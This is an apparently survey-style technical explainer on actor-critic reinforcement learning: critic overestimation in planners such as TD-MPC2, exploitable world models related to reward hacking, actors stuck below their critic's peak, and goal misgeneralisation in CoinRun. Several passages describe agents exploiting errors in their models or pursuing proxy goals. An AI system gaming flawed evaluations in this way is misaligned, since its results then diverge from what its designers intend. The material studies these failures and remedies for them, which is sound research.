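3. Training moves the policy network towards actions the critic overrates, which raises the targets further.
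4. If the policy network controlled the robot, the robot would try the overrated actions, and the poor results would lower the estimates. The planner often finds something better, so the robot doesn't try them and the errors remain.

A world of six states, two of which end the episode, illustrates the last step. The planner looks one step ahead and does not discount rewards. The good end state is worth 4 and the bad one 0, but the critic assigns 6 to the bad one. In the version below, the payoff of 10 comes from Lin and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

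| Start | Predicted total for the good end | Predicted total for the bad end | Planner's choice | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Good end | 10 |
| Right | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Bad end | 0 |

When the agent starts from the left, the reward along the way outweighs the critic's mistake. The agent collects 10 every time and never visits the bad end state, so it never learns that its estimate of 6 for that state is wrong. When it starts from the right, the rewards along the way are equal, so the same mistake leads it to the bad end state. An agent that simply headed for the end state with the higher estimate would have gone to the bad one on its first trip from the left, received 0 and corrected the critic.

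In this small world the planner only delays the correction, because one trip from the right is enough to fix the estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that in larger worlds the estimate may never be corrected, because errors accumulate over rounds of training and increase the mismatch between the planner and the policy network.

Their theorems give this argument limited support. One gives an upper bound on the gap between the planner's returns and the policy network's. The bound depends on the previous round's gap and critic error, so it can grow from round to round, but a growing bound does not prove that the gap itself grows. Another shows that a gap in returns implies a difference in behaviour, but with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, even the largest possible gap guarantees a difference of only half a percentage point in action probabilities.

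In a more informative experiment, the planner looked only one step ahead on humanoid running instead of the usual three, and the critic's error grew almost steadily over two million training steps. With three-step plans, the error rose faster at first, but its growth then slowed, and the robot eventually received more reward than with one-step plans.

### Why longer plans reduce the damage

Looking further ahead makes the agent less dependent on its critic. Lin and colleagues give a limit on the planner's shortfall, meaning how much less it earns than the best policy. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, the shortfall in the long run is at most

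2/(1 − γᴴ) × [ M + P/2 + γᴴ (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² × E ]

Here E is the critic's largest error, and P is the planner's suboptimality, the gap in score between its plan and the best-scoring one. M reflects errors in the world model and grows with H because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

A longer plan reduces the effect of the critic's errors in two ways. The critic's estimate comes later, so it is discounted more. The limit also includes the loss from a misjudgement once every H steps instead of at every step, and this matters more. At γ = 0.99, planning three steps ahead instead of one cuts the weight on the critic's error by about two thirds, while discounting alone would cut it by only 2 per cent. But a longer plan also makes the agent depend more on its world model.

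Lin and colleagues use this result to explain how TD-MPC2 can perform well on some tasks despite its overestimates. The result is useful for comparing horizons but not for predicting a robot's performance, because with γ = 0.99 and three steps, the limit is about 1.3 million times the critic's error, plus the other terms.

Comparing more plans makes the planner more likely to choose one that the critic overrates, while making each plan longer reduces this risk by giving the critic less influence over the choice.

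### Keeping the policy network close to the planner

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, TD-M(PC)², changes only how the policy network learns. Training still favours actions with a high Q and some randomness, but it now also favours actions that the planner was likely to choose in the past:

Q(s, a) + β log μ(a | s) + randomness bonus

Here μ(a | s) is the probability that the planner chose action a in state s when it collected the data, and β sets the strength of the constraint. The planner can still explore, but the policy network chooses actions more like those in the data, so the critic's targets rely less on extrapolation.

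The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and adds no computation. The constraint stays off until the critic's scores pass a threshold, because imposing it too early sometimes trapped the agent in poor behaviour.

Overestimation fell substantially on all four tasks in the table. The average return at the end of training was more than double TD-MPC2's across a set of humanoid locomotion tasks. The average rose only slightly on seven other tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, though there were clear gains on three of the dog tasks. The new agents tended to move cautiously, while TD-MPC2's movements were exaggerated.

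Lin and colleagues also tried a much weaker constraint, with β reduced from 1 to 0.05, and a version in which the policy network only imitated the planner's past actions and ignored the critic. On the two tasks they tested, all three versions performed about equally well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to recorded behaviour. In the imitation version, though, the critic still scored the ends of the planner's plans.

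They advise against another common remedy, lowering the critic's scores for actions missing from the data, because they think it would keep the planner from trying anything new. Byrnes raises the same objection on a larger scale.

### Dream-MPC

When Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a simulated running dog, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated by the end. Spieler and Behnke concluded that the cause might be more complex than systematic overestimation.

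Dream-MPC takes five plans suggested by the policy network and uses gradient ascent to raise each one's score. This needs 15 world-model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's sampling planner. Dream-MPC's plans stay closer to the policy network's choices, which limits both the mismatch and exploration. It performed worse than the sampling planner when used during training on difficult tasks such as the running dog.

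To find out why, they tested TD-MPC2 critics on a policy much stronger than TD-MPC2's own. It came from BMPC, a variant whose policy network learns by imitating its planner. A critic trained without any planner gave almost the same low value to good and bad episodes. A critic trained with the usual sampling planner also undervalued the episodes, but by much less. Sampling many plans had apparently led the robot to try good actions that the policy network would not have found, and this partly corrected the critic.

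These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' explanation. The critic can learn about good behaviour from the planner's data, but that data can leave out the policy network's own mistakes. When Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 without a planner, which removes the mismatch, the critic made only small errors about its own policy. The robot still performed worse because the policy itself was poor. BMPC reduces the mismatch by imitation, and had smaller value errors and more stable training than TD-MPC2.

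### Testing a penalty on uncertain plans

*Dream-MPC* also includes a small test of the proposal to penalise uncertain plans. TD-MPC2 has five critics and BMPC has two. At each step of a plan, the planner multiplies the average of the agent's critics' estimates by their standard deviation and subtracts 1 per cent of the result.

In a version of BMPC with five critics, tested on the running dog, disagreement between the critics was a useful warning sign of low return. Its rank correlation with return was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on how the agent chose its actions. Its correlation with the size of the value error was weaker, at 0.46 to 0.68.

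Acting on the warning was less successful. Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to trained agents and compared their average scores on three sets of eight tasks:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (varied simulated robots) | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (robot arm, success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

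The large drop on HumanoidBench came almost entirely from one task, reaching for a point in space, where TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. The form of the penalty may explain this, because multiplying all the critics' estimates by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred, and this task has by far the highest returns. BMPC's score on the task also fell sharply, but the penalty raised its scores on five of the other seven humanoid tasks. A badly scaled penalty can clearly ruin an agent's performance, but these results are weak evidence that every penalty of this kind would.

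### When the world model is wrong

Planners also select for errors in the world model. If the coffee robot's world model predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door, the plan that goes through the door will look fastest.

To define this failure, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if some policy earns more than another in reality but less in the model. Suppose going round the door earns 6 in both, while driving at the door earns −5 in reality and 7 in the model. The model is exploitable because the ranking of these two policies in the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality.

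The definition is adapted from one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking belongs to the intention-to-reward gap because the designers have chosen the wrong reward, whereas model exploitation can happen even with the right one.

Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. In model exploitation, one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. One can construct a second reward that favours whatever the first policy does more often than the other in the real world. The first policy then scores higher in the real world under the second reward, but lower under the original.

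A pair of reward functions can be hackable even when prediction errors cannot change how either one ranks policies. Suppose one function rewards pressing a left button and the other rewards pressing a right button. They rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But each reward depends only on which button is pressed, so a mistaken prediction about what happens next cannot change either ranking.

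The paper's main theorem is that almost every imperfect world model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy has the same return, either in reality or in the model. The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction produce two policies that are ranked one way in the model and the other way in reality. If no policy has such a change, the paper proves that the two rankings agree completely.

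The problem remains even if the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. With finitely many states and actions, the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with all small variations of that policy.

### The safe planning horizon

The theorem does not show that a reversal will be large or that a planner will choose a policy affected by one. Two policies of almost equal value might swap ranks with almost no loss of reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if the two policies' values differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model.

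Let δ be the world model's largest error, meaning the most probability it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Because of the square root, an effective horizon ten times as long allows reversals up to a hundred times as large, unless the model becomes more accurate.

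An exact version of the rule gives a tighter limit. If h is the effective horizon, the largest possible reversal is

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 when γ is 0.9, and about 50 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. No tighter limit holds in general, because the paper constructs a case that reaches this one. Other models may fall well below it. In one of the paper's examples, the limit was 8.79 and the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

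TD-MPC2's three-step planning horizon is different from its effective horizon, which can still be long because the critic estimates the return from everything after the third step. The safe horizon applies more directly to agents like Dreamer, whose actor learns inside the world model. In these agents, a shortcut that exists only in the world model can mislead the critic as well as the actor, because both learn from imagined returns.

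### Repairing the world model

Many methods deal with an unreliable world model by keeping the agent away from situations where the model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) argue in *RENEW* that this limits what the agent can do, and propose using human judgements to repair the model. A person compares two short sequences generated by the model and picks the more physically realistic one. The question must be about realism, because someone asked which sequence does better at the task might prefer one in which a robot reaches its goal quickly by passing through a wall.

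For two sequences A and B, training assumes that

P(person prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^(L(B) − L(A)))

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the sequence's transitions. If the model finds a normal route and a route through a wall equally likely, this formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the person prefers the normal one. When the person does prefer it, training makes the normal route more likely in the model relative to the route through the wall.

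Each answer carries little information. Simple models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW makes better use of the comparisons by training several models and starting the imagined sequences in places where the models disagree. The table shows the share of transitions that models of simulated mazes predicted correctly, before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

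| Maze size | Before repair | Starting points chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training with random starting points made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random sampling can overwrite correct predictions, and that RENEW avoids this by concentrating on the model's likely mistakes.

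In all these tests, a program that knew the true transitions made the comparisons, so it is unclear how well human judgements would work. The maze tests measured the models' accuracy and uncertainty but did not check whether a planner could still exploit the repaired models.

High average accuracy may not be enough for reliable planning, because the safe horizon depends on the model's worst prediction. A maze model that is right 97 per cent of the time but confidently predicts a passage through one wall has a δ of 1, so for a small ε the guarantee covers little more than a single step. If the false passage would be a shortcut, a planner that compares enough routes will probably find it.

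## Why an actor may not maximise the critic's score

A planner that searches hard tends to find its critic's mistakes. Many actors have the opposite trouble and never reach the critic's highest score. Sometimes training fails to get them there. In other agents the designers gave the actor a target that includes more than the critic's score, so even perfect training would leave a difference. Actor suboptimality in a state s, which is

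(highest Q(s, a) over all actions a) − Q(s, the actor's action)

can be positive in both cases, though only the first is a failure of optimisation.

An agent with only a handful of possible actions can score them all and take the best. A robot arm whose joints accept any torque has infinitely many possible actions, so most designs train a network to output a good one. Each training step moves the network's output in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. This method, called gradient ascent, stops wherever every small change would lower the score, even if a very different action would score much higher.

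### An accurate critic with a stuck actor

*AFU* (Perrin-Gilbert, 2024) gives a very small example with one state and one decision, where the action a is a number between −1 and 1. The reward is 5 − 100(a − 0.1)² if a is at least −0.6, and 0 otherwise. The best action is 0.1, which earns 5. The reward falls steeply on both sides of 0.1. On the lower side, it reaches −44 at a = −0.6, then jumps to 0 for anything lower.

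The agent ran soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm whose actor outputs a bell-shaped distribution over actions and receives a bonus for randomness. After 20,000 training steps, the critic matched the reward function very closely, but the actor had settled on actions below −0.6, where the reward is 0.

The actor got there in two stages. Early in training, its policy is broad and scores badly around the best action because many of its choices land on the slopes. A policy spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.6 would average −3.3. Imprecision doesn't lower the score on the flat stretch at the far left, so the actor drifts that way. Later, the policy's randomness shrinks to a preset target. A bell curve that narrow, centred on 0.1, would average about 4.2, but the drop to −44 now lies between the actor and the peak, and the gradient at the edge of the drop pushes the actor back.

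To check whether the randomness bonus had made the left side the better choice, Perrin-Gilbert trained SAC again with the centre of the policy locked at 0. The actor's training loss, which includes the bonus, was much lower than before, so the free actor had failed to minimise its own loss.

AFU addresses this by training a second network to estimate the highest-scoring action, using recorded actions as well as the actor's own. Training then removes any part of the actor's gradient that points away from this estimate. With this fix, the agent quickly found the best action. The fix made little difference on seven standard simulated robot tasks, possibly because local peaks are rare in them.

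The critic's highest peak can also shift suddenly from one action to a distant one. If two distant actions score 5.0 and 4.9, and the critic's estimate of the second rises by 0.2, the highest score rises by only 0.1, but the second action is now the best. An actor that moves in small steps may stay at the old peak. For this reason, AFU's critic learns the highest score directly and doesn't rely on the actor to find it.

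### Several actors for one critic

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in larger tasks in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*. They restricted standard simulated robots so that only actions inside certain regions work. In the restricted hopping and walking robots, any other action produces zero torque, as might happen in worn machinery. On a restricted pendulum, they tested TD3, an algorithm whose actor outputs a single action and gets no bonus for randomness. The actor settled at a local maximum of its critic's score, below the highest score available.

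A bigger actor network may not solve this problem. Large networks often escape poor solutions during ordinary training because they have so many weights to adjust, but the critic's peaks lie in the space of actions, and the task determines their shape.

The remedy, SAVO, trains several actors in succession. Suppose the critic's scores have peaks at 3, 4 and 7, and the first actor stops at 4. The second actor trains on scores in which everything below 4 is raised to 4, so it can't get stuck on the peak at 3. A third actor trains on scores raised in the same way to the best result so far. The agent then executes whichever proposed action the critic scores highest, so the extra actors can never lower the score of the chosen action. Because the flattened regions have no gradient, in practice the later actors train on smoothed approximations of these scores.

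Across seven tasks, including restricted robots and a recommender system with 10,000 items, SAVO beat a single actor, an ensemble of actors, an evolutionary search, and a method that samples actions near the actor's output. In one comparison on simulated robots, SAVO's return rose from about 1,100 for the smallest version tested to 3,500 for the largest, and the time per decision doubled to 0.12 seconds.

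In the most telling test, Jain and colleagues took a fully trained agent with three actors and removed all but the first, keeping the critic fixed. Performance fell significantly. Since the critic had not changed, the loss came from the remaining actor's failure to find actions that the critic already scored highly. Periodically resetting a TD3 agent's networks did not help in a maze task. On ordinary, unrestricted robots, a single actor did as well as several.

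### What the shortfall costs in practice

One way to detect actor suboptimality with little computation is to draw several actions from the actor and take the one the critic scores highest. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. One kind of actor was trained on the critic's scores. The other was trained only to imitate the recordings, and the critic was used only when it came to choosing actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

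| Actions sampled | Puzzle, critic-trained actor | Puzzle, imitating actor | Moving cubes, imitating actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 69 |
| 4 | 72 | 64 | 77 |
| 8 | 65 | 76 | 69 |
| 16 | 69 | 78 | 69 |
| 32 | 66 | 76 | 62 |

Sampling two actions and taking the one the critic scored higher doubled the critic-trained actor's success rate. The actor could evidently produce better actions, and the critic could score them higher, but training had not made the actor produce them reliably. The extra samples alone do not explain the gains, since picking at random from 32 samples on the cube task gave only 7 per cent success.

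Sampling more actions stopped helping after a point. On the cube task, success fell from 77 to 62 per cent as the number of samples increased from 4 to 32, several times more than the variation between runs. Lin, Shan and colleagues attribute this to rare, unfamiliar actions that the critic overrates. For the critic-trained actor on the puzzle, the differences beyond four samples are within the noise. These figures measure the shortfall's effect on success, not its size in critic score. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, because methods of this kind keep the actor close to the recordings.

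On standard robot tasks, an actor's failure to maximise the critic's score seems to do little harm. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) began with an algorithm that has no actor and solves an optimisation problem for each action. They then trained an actor to approximate the solutions. The objective is a weighted sum of critic estimates from every round of training, plus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Averaged over four simulated robots, the actor's normalised return was 1.18, compared with 1.03 and 1.25 for two numerical solvers, each with a margin of about 0.1. Training took about 10 minutes per task with the actor, and 42 and 83 minutes with the solvers. The solvers can also stop at local peaks, so the comparison does not show that the actor found the best actions.

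Gao and colleagues also prove how actor and critic errors affect the final result. If the objective has a single valley or peak in each state, the actor's error contributes less as training goes on, but the critic's error remains. However, the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the actor's shortfall. The weights in the sum keep growing and total 5,050 after 100 rounds, so the actor needs increasing relative precision to stay within that limit. The errors cannot be computed exactly, and sampled measurements support the assumption but do not verify it.

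Some designers remove the actor. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on industrial process control, describes using a numerical solver to maximise the critic's score at each step. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) restricts the form of the critic so that its maximum is easy to find. Either change can narrow the critic-to-actor gap, but the agent then also becomes more likely to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates.

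### Climbing the critic is not climbing the return

Even an actor that follows the critic's gradient perfectly may not be improving the return. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, worked out the exact difference. It requires four quantities:

- θ stands for the actor's weights, and J(θ) for the return to expect from its policy.
- C(θ) is the critic's average score for the actor's choices at the start of a task. Both J and C carry a factor of 1 − γ.
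- δ(s, a) is the critic's residual, which is the Bellman error when the target uses the actor's next action. It is positive where the current score is below the target.
- d is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps counting for less.

The return equals the critic's score at the start plus the average residual along the way. Taking gradients of both sides gives the theorem:

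∇J(θ) − ∇C(θ) = ∇ E[δ(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d

The usual actor update performs gradient ascent on C and treats the critic as independent of the policy, so it leaves out the right-hand side.

The coffee robot shows how this can matter. Take its half-trained critic, which scores driving at 2, filling the cup at 5 and carrying it back at 10, and suppose it scores waiting at the desk at 3. The actor currently waits, but would fetch the coffee if it ever reached the kitchen. Without the factor of 1 − γ, the sums are these:

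| Action at the desk | Critic's score | Discounted residuals | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 2 | 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Wait | 3 | −0.3 at every step, −3 in total | 0 |

An actor trained to increase the critic's score keeps waiting. The residuals contain the information needed to correct this, but the actor's update never uses them.

A change to the actor affects the average residual in two ways. It changes the next action, which is part of δ, and it changes which states the robot visits. A common form of the update weights the critic's scores by how often the policy visits each state. This accounts for the first effect but not the second. If the residual is zero everywhere, both effects vanish and the usual update is correct.

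The corrected algorithm, Residual Actor-Critic, adds a second critic that learns in the same way as the first but with δ in place of the reward. It therefore estimates the total future residual, which is 4.2 for driving and −3 for waiting. The actor is trained to increase the sum of the two critics' scores, so the robot drives.

In a small grid world, this algorithm learned fastest. The common form of the update reached a similar return but needed over 150,000 more steps. Adding the correction to SAC also sped up learning on three simulated control tasks and raised the final return on one. Some of the benefit might have come from training the critics more, so Wen, Kumar and colleagues also gave plain SAC ten critic updates for every actor update. That helped a good deal, but the corrected version was still better.

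The algorithm is not exact, as the theorem is, because it depends on another learned estimate. On the control tasks, the residuals had to be clipped because large ones made the second critic unstable. The correction also does not reduce sampling noise, which is a separate reason the gradients Ilyas and colleagues measured were so poor.

### Bonuses for randomness

SAC's actor maximises its average score plus a temperature times its entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are, and is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for an even chance between two actions. Suppose the critic scores two actions 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. Always taking the better action gives a total of 1. Taking it 73 per cent of the time gives 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, which is the highest total possible. In general, the best policy under the bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(score/temperature),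 so the probability of the worse action is

1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27

A perfectly trained actor therefore takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it would do so about once in 22,000 decisions.

The average sacrifice in score is modest. With two actions, it never exceeds 0.28 times the temperature, whatever the gap between their scores, because the actor chooses the worse action less often as the gap grows. But a small average can include rare disasters. If the critic correctly scores a disastrous action 10 points below a safe one, and the temperature is 1, the actor has more than a one in three chance of choosing the disaster at least once in 10,000 decisions.

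SAC's critic normally counts future bonuses for randomness as part of an action's value, so the actor and critic share one objective. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives the actor and critic separate weights for the bonus. For agents that store values in a table, it proves an error bound that includes a term for the mismatch between the weights. This term is zero when the weights are equal.

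An agent with several critics may have more than one "critic's score". *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) notes that the estimate used to train the actor may differ from both the critic and its target copy. Suppose two critics give action A scores of 10 and 6, and action B scores of 8 and 7. The average favours A and the minimum favours B. An actor trained to maximise the minimum will look suboptimal to an engineer who checks it against the average, even though it chooses the action that scores best on its training objective.

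### Penalties for leaving recorded behaviour

An agent that learns from fixed recordings cannot try an overrated action and discover the mistake. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) distinguishes two common safeguards. Designers can train the critic to give lower scores to actions that lack support in the recordings, or they can keep the actor close to the recorded behaviour. Only the second stops the actor from simply maximising the critic's score. The constraint that reduced TD-MPC2's overestimates is of this second kind.

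Suppose the critic scores action A at 10 and action B at 8, and that A makes up 1 per cent of the recorded actions and B 50 per cent. Suppose also that the actor maximises the score plus β times the natural logarithm of that frequency, which penalises rare actions. With β = 1, the totals are 5.4 for A and 7.3 for B, so the actor takes B. With β = 0.1, they are 9.5 and 7.9, so it takes A. The stronger penalty stops the agent from acting on A's score if that score is an error, but makes the agent lose 2 points if both scores are correct.

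Lin, Shan and colleagues measured how far a critic can shift an actor's choices. They defined a region meant to contain 95 per cent of an imitating policy's actions. After further training, the imitating policy's actions fell outside the region 7 per cent of the time, while those of two actors trained with the critic's scores did so 17 and 31 per cent of the time. The critic also tended to give higher scores to actions outside the region. Its errors may have led the actors to choose those actions, although a correct critic would also lead an actor to depart from the actions in mediocre recordings.

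Penalties on the critic involve a similar compromise. In one test, a penalty strength of 2 kept the most actions inside the region, but success peaked at a strength of 10 and declined at higher strengths. Lin, Shan and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty flattens all the scores, so the critic can no longer distinguish good actions from bad. A more basic problem, according to *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that algorithms biased towards their recordings struggle wherever the recordings are poor.

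### Imitated and learned planning

A policy network trained to imitate a search, as in MuZero, copies the search's bad choices along with the good ones. If the network outputs a single action, it can also fail by averaging the search's choices. For example, if the search steers left of a pillar half the time and right the other half, the network may steer into the pillar.

Sommer and Schilling compared such an imitator, L2O-MPC, with their own learned planner, RP1, and with two sampling searches, CEM and MPPI. L2O-MPC was trained to copy a large MPPI search. All four planned with the same kind of learned critic and the same pretrained world model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

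| Task | CEM | MPPI | L2O-MPC | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching, tight tolerance | 63.3 | 70.3 | 46.7 | 95.3 |
| Two rooms, distant goal | 73.0 | 68.0 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Moving a cube, nearby goal | 80.0 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 92.7 |

The imitator did much worse than MPPI on the first task and much better on the second, so it isn't just a weaker copy.

RP1 begins with a plan of all zeros and revises it eight times. Its only information about the situation and the goal comes from the current plan, the critic's score and the score's gradient. It does not have to follow the gradient and can learn when the gradient is misleading. However, training still rewards it for the critic's score of the final plan and, with less weight, for the average score along the way.

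It does better than searches that use far more rollouts, perhaps because they miss the high-scoring plans. A plan for the cube task consists of 125 numbers, and each search draws only 300 samples per round. Alternatively, the searches may find plans that score well because the critic is wrong. The arm task results fit this second explanation, since CEM succeeded more often when it scored plans by their distance from the goal (80.3 per cent) than when it used the critic (63.3 per cent). Success rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the critic scores that each planner reached would help.

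RP1 exploits errors in the world model. In some of its failures on the cube task, the gripper missed the cube but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Sommer and Schilling collected real episodes with the trained planner, used them to correct the world model, and retrained the planner. This reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another.

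### Telling a safeguard from a different aim

When an actor does not choose the action its critic scores highest, an engineer can start by evaluating the actor's full training objective, including every bonus and penalty, at that action. If the objective is better there than at the actor's chosen action, the actor is stuck, as SAC was when Perrin-Gilbert locked its policy near the peak. If it is worse, the bonuses and penalties explain the choice.

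A regular pattern of departures from the critic's score is weaker evidence of a different aim than it might seem. The stuck SAC actor was trained on the critic's score and a randomness bonus. Because it goes to the left-hand side every time, an observer could easily conclude that it was pursuing something there when it had only got stuck.

Whether departing from the critic's maximum protects the agent depends on what the critic has got wrong. A rough test is to let the critic choose among more and more of the actor's samples. The actor was missing good actions if the return rises, but once the return falls, the departure was protecting the agent from the critic's errors. In experiments by Lin, Shan and colleagues, the return peaked at 4 samples on the cube task and at about 16 on the puzzle, so the safe amount of optimisation on one task is a poor guide to the safe amount on another.

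A deliberate penalty for departing from recorded behaviour is a more lasting protection than a weak optimiser, but it also makes the actor copy the habits of whoever produced the recordings. Suppose the coffee robot learned from an operator who always drove it the long way round, past a friend's desk. The critic scores the short route higher, but a strong enough penalty will keep the robot on the long one. The detour then comes from a penalty added for safety, not from the reward function.

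An engineer who knows about the penalty can find this by comparing the robot's routes with the recordings. These checks won't reveal a difference that appears only in untested situations.

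## Actors and critics that learn different goals

An actor and a critic can agree throughout training and still favour different things in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) first demonstrated this with an agent that had learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game.

The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin ends the level and earns 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

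Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function is correct throughout, so there is no gap between what the designers intended and what they rewarded. The failure doesn't require mesa-optimisation either, since the agent may have learned only a simple habit, such as "move right".

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how well two explanations predict a recorded path: an agent heading for some goal, or a fixed rule that picks each move based on what lies directly ahead. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, so the CoinRun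 evidence comes from further experiments.

### The coin, the wall and the way right

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected its scores for 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's score was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

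| Level | Source of reward | Where the critic's score peaks | Where the actor goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The coin, beside the end wall | Near the end wall | To the coin |
| Coin moved | The coin, wherever it lies | Near the end wall | To the end wall, usually missing the coin |
| End wall permeable | The coin | Just before the end wall | Through the wall and onwards |

Langosco and colleagues say that the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A proxy is a substitute goal that gives the same results as the real one during training. The critic used the wall as a proxy for the coin, which fails when the coin moves. The actor then learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the wall, and this fails when the wall no longer stops it.

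Going through the wall does not by itself prove that the actor and critic learned different goals. In training, one more step from the highest-scoring position earned the 10 points, so an actor with the same goal as the critic might also have taken that step. The stronger evidence is that the actor kept going after it had received no reward and the critic's score had fallen. However, the view beyond the wall was unfamiliar to both the actor and the critic, so the low scores there may reflect poor extrapolation as much as a preference for the wall.

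The evidence that the critic values the wall is stronger than the evidence that it does not respond to the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described an earlier stage of the project, in which the critic seemed to respond slightly to the coin and much more strongly to the approaching wall. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the interpretability tools they used, pointed out that they had used the altered levels to choose which internal features to examine. This could have hidden a weaker response to the coin.

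To explain why the actor and critic might learn different proxies, jbkjr and Langosco suggest that moving right is an especially simple rule for choosing actions. The critic scores situations, not actions, so its proxy must be something visible, such as a wall.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict the return it needs to know how many parts are left. When Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks in tests on 16 games, the actor's network held 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the critic's held 35 per cent more. The CoinRun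 agent's actor and critic learned different proxies even though they shared most of one network.

### Why an exact critic might not have helped

The CoinRun agent was model-free and trained with PPO, so its critic made the actor's updates less noisy but did not help choose actions.

The critic can still strongly influence training. At the settings Langosco and colleagues used, a reward 50 steps ahead enters an action's update with a weight of (0.999 × 0.95)⁵⁰, or about 7 per cent, so most of the signal that far from the coin comes from changes in the critic's estimate. The value the critic placed on the wall may have taught the actor to move right, but rewards from the coin favoured the same movement, and the experiment does not separate the two influences.

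Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value function, though they did not test this. In every training level the coin was beside the wall, so a critic that recognised coins and one that recognised only walls could have given identical scores. The actor would then have received identical updates from either critic and could have learned the same habit. The critics' scores would differ only in levels where the coin had moved, and the actor doesn't use them there.

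### Would a planner split in the same way?

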